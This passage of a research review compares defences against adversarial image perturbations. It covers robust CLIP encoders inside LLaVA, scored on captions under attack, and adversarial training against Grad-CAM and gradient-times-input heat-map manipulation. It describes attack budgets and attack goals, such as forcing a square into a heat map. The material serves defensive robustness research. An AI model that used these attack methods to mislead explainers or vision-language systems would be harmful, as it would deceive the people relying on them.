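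The table gives COCO scores for LLaVA at an attack budget of 8/255, twice the largest budget in the FARE caption tests. The attack is similar to the one Schlarmann and colleagues used in those tests.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | Attacked | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 121.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 77.3 | 11.3 | 15 |
| FARE-4 | short fine-tuning on ImageNet images | 108.7 | 17.9 | 16 |
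| AdvXL-H | web images with text, then ImageNet labels | 106.3 | 43.9 | 41 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web images with text | 120.3 | 53.1 | 44 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web images with text | 122.7 | 57.2 | 47 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, which is about as large as the original CLIP encoder, keeps almost all of the clean score and scores three times as high as FARE-4 under attack. The drop on clean images therefore depends on which robust encoder is used, at least for COCO captions. On TextVQA, accuracy still falls from 42.9 to 39.0 percent.

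However, to use the large robust encoders, Malik and colleagues also trained a new projection layer and adapted the language model, so part of the gain could come from those changes. Most of it is unlikely to, because the ViT-B/16 in the table had the same kind of training inside LLaVA and did poorly.

AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H both went through adversarial training on web images with text, but AdvXL-H was then adversarially trained further to classify ImageNet images. That extra step made its captions worse on both clean and attacked images. As with TeCoA, training an encoder to be a robust ImageNet classifier isn't the best way to get robust text.

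The results at 4/255, including an even better score of 102.3 for AdvXLCLIP-L, come from a weaker attack that uses only one human caption per image. FARE-4 scores 67.2 under that attack, but a version of it for smaller images scored 40.9 at the same budget under Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger attack. The 102.3 is therefore probably too high as well.

Malik and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder in LLaVA and using adversarial training on the parts that turn its features into text. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and under the strong attack it was zero. This makes sense if the attack removes information that the language model needs, because training the language model can't restore that information. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the average caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and the accuracy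 of answers from 25.9 to 30.2 percent. This suggests that developers of explainers should make the encoder robust first.

A repair that takes less compute is to add random noise to each image before encoding it. For an ordinary CLIP encoder, noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images from 0.53 to 0.71, and caption quality recovered to about that of the robust models. The improvement held against an attacker who averaged over many draws of noise, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence.

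### Heat maps from adversarially trained classifiers

Heat maps contain no sentences, but unlike captions, they explain a classifier's decision, so they allow a more direct test of whether a robust classifier has robust explanations.

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, ran such a test at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer produces several activation maps a_k, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each one by w_k, the average gradient of the class score with respect to its activations, and enlarges the sum to the size of the image:

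$$\text{heat map}=\text{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_k a_k\Big)$$

The classifiers were small networks (ResNet20) trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack budget was 8/255. Some attacks changed only the heat map, while others also changed the predicted class. In each case, the attacker tried either to push the map as far as possible from the original or to turn it into a square in a corner of the image. Seven people judged sample maps to set the threshold for counting a square as successful.

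Without a defence, an attack on both the class and the heat map changed the class of every image and produced the square on 99.3 percent of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers with three standard forms of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), none of which takes the heat map into account. After this training, attacks that had to keep the class produced the square on 0 percent of the images. When these attacks aimed to change the map in any direction, they moved it by a mean squared error of at most 0.023, compared with 0.339 for an attack on both outputs of the undefended classifiers.

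The three kinds of training lowered the classifiers' accuracy on clean images from at least 91.57 percent to between 74.6 and 79.8 percent, a loss of about 12 to 17 points. Hahnemann and colleagues report losses of 5 to 22 points across all the defences they tested, including some designed for explanations. The fine-tuning also changed the heat maps of clean images by up to 0.047, more than the class-preserving attacks changed them afterwards.

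Training that also penalised changes in the heat map was mostly no better, and it took about six times as long. One version, trained against the attack that leaves the class unchanged but draws the square in the heat map, failed against that attack on 99.9 percent of images. Hahnemann and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear.

Their attacks were stronger than most, with 500 rounds and settings tuned separately for each model, but they still failed to find some large changes in the heat map. On one model trained with a heat-map penalty, an attack on the class alone moved the map by 0.043 on average. With the same budget, an attack designed to change the class and move the map as far as possible moved it by only 0.025. The same reversal appears in the seven other models trained with a heat-map penalty and on attacks that changed the class without deliberately moving the map. The figures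 for ordinary adversarial training may therefore also be too favourable.

### Robust accuracy without a robust heat map

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, arguing that a robust classifier does not guarantee robust explanations.

They mostly used *gradient × input*, which multiplies each pixel value by the gradient of the class score at that pixel. The attacker tries to make the heat map of one image look like that of another. The measure of robustness is the distance between the two maps after the attack, so a larger distance means a less successful attack.

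Their first result agrees with the Karlsruhe study. As they increased the strength of TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 34.87 percent, and the remaining distance rose from 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 11.6 × 10⁻⁷.

They then added a term to the adversarial training loss:

$$\lambda\,\lVert I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\rVert^2$$

where I is the heat map and ζ is random noise. A positive λ *flattens* the map's response to noise, and a negative λ *sharpens* it. The table gives the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the distance after the attack as a share of the distance before it.

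| Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Distance before | Distance after | Share remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 44 |
| Adversarial | 29.09 | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68 |
| Adversarial, flattened | 29.69 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67 |
| Adversarial, sharpened | 29.32 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52 |

The three adversarially trained networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, but the remaining distance ranges from 8.0 to 36.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated.

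Much of this range existed before the attack. Suppose the weights in each heat map add up to 1, and two maps highlight different pixels. If each map spreads its weight evenly over 100 pixels, the squared distance between them is 0.02. If each spreads it evenly over only 10 pixels, the squared distance is 0.2, ten times as large, even without an attack. The paper's examples show that sharpening did produce more concentrated maps.

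Measured by the share remaining, the flattened network is about as robust as the one with plain adversarial training, and the sharpened network is less robust than both. The claim still holds to some extent, since networks with shares of 52 and 68 percent are equally accurate under attack. But which network has the most robust heat maps depends on the measure. On a smaller network, adversarial training lowered the share from 60 to 41 percent but slightly raised the remaining distance.

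Some of the paper's other results also warrant caution. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, one adversarially trained network has 62.85 percent accuracy on clean images and 73.98 percent under attack. Accuracy under attack should not be higher, because the attacker could always leave an image unchanged. Also, flattening improves the robustness of explanations according to the paper's conclusion, but reduces it according to the tables and introduction.

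### Do the two heat-map studies conflict?

They mostly answer different questions.

| | Hahnemann and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Grad-CAM, from the last convolutional layer | mainly gradient × input, from the pixels |
| Networks | ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | several networks on six sets of images |
| Attacker's aim | a square, or any large change | the heat map of another image |
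| Main measure | movement from the original map, and share of successful squares | distance left to the other image's map |
| Comparison | classifiers with and without adversarial training | classifiers with similar robust accuracy but different heat-map training |

Adversarial training can make heat maps more robust in most cases, but it does not guarantee it. In the example with two features, an encoder that limits the attacker to moving each feature by 0.5 prevents a change of class, but an explanation that requires a > 0.9 still fails.

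The Karlsruhe results include the reverse case, a network with fragile classifications whose heat maps resisted one kind of attack. Its accuracy was only 9.6 percent under an attack on the class, but attacks that kept the class, which it had been trained against, could draw the square on just 0.2 percent of its heat maps. Resistance to one false explanation doesn't imply resistance to others, however. When an attacker changed the class and pushed the map in any direction, this network's map moved more than five times as far as that of a similar network trained on attacks against the class.

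### What carries over to sentences

The encoder replacements are the better guide to written explanations, because a language model that reads an encoder's features can produce both captions and explanations. NLX-GPT is the closest case, since it uses the kind of frozen CLIP encoder that FARE is meant to replace without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't examine explanations, though, and an explanation needs the details that distinguish two species, while a caption can rely on the main objects in a picture.

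If an explainer receives the predicted label as well as the features, as Hendricks and colleagues' does, a more robust classifier could help by making both correct more often under attack. In the attribute models, adversarial training of the classifier also restored part of the accuracy that the attributes had lost, which supports the claim about features.

The heat-map results apply most directly to Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline, which also starts from a convolutional network's activations and the credit each neuron receives. A heat map can shift slightly without misleading anyone, but the pipeline keeps only ten neurons, so a small shift in credit can replace one of them and make the text mention volcanoes instead of water.

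A robust classifier doesn't protect an explainer that computes its features with a separate encoder. It can keep the label correct on more images, but the explainer's features remain as fragile as before. The developer would also have to replace the explainer's encoder with a more robust one.
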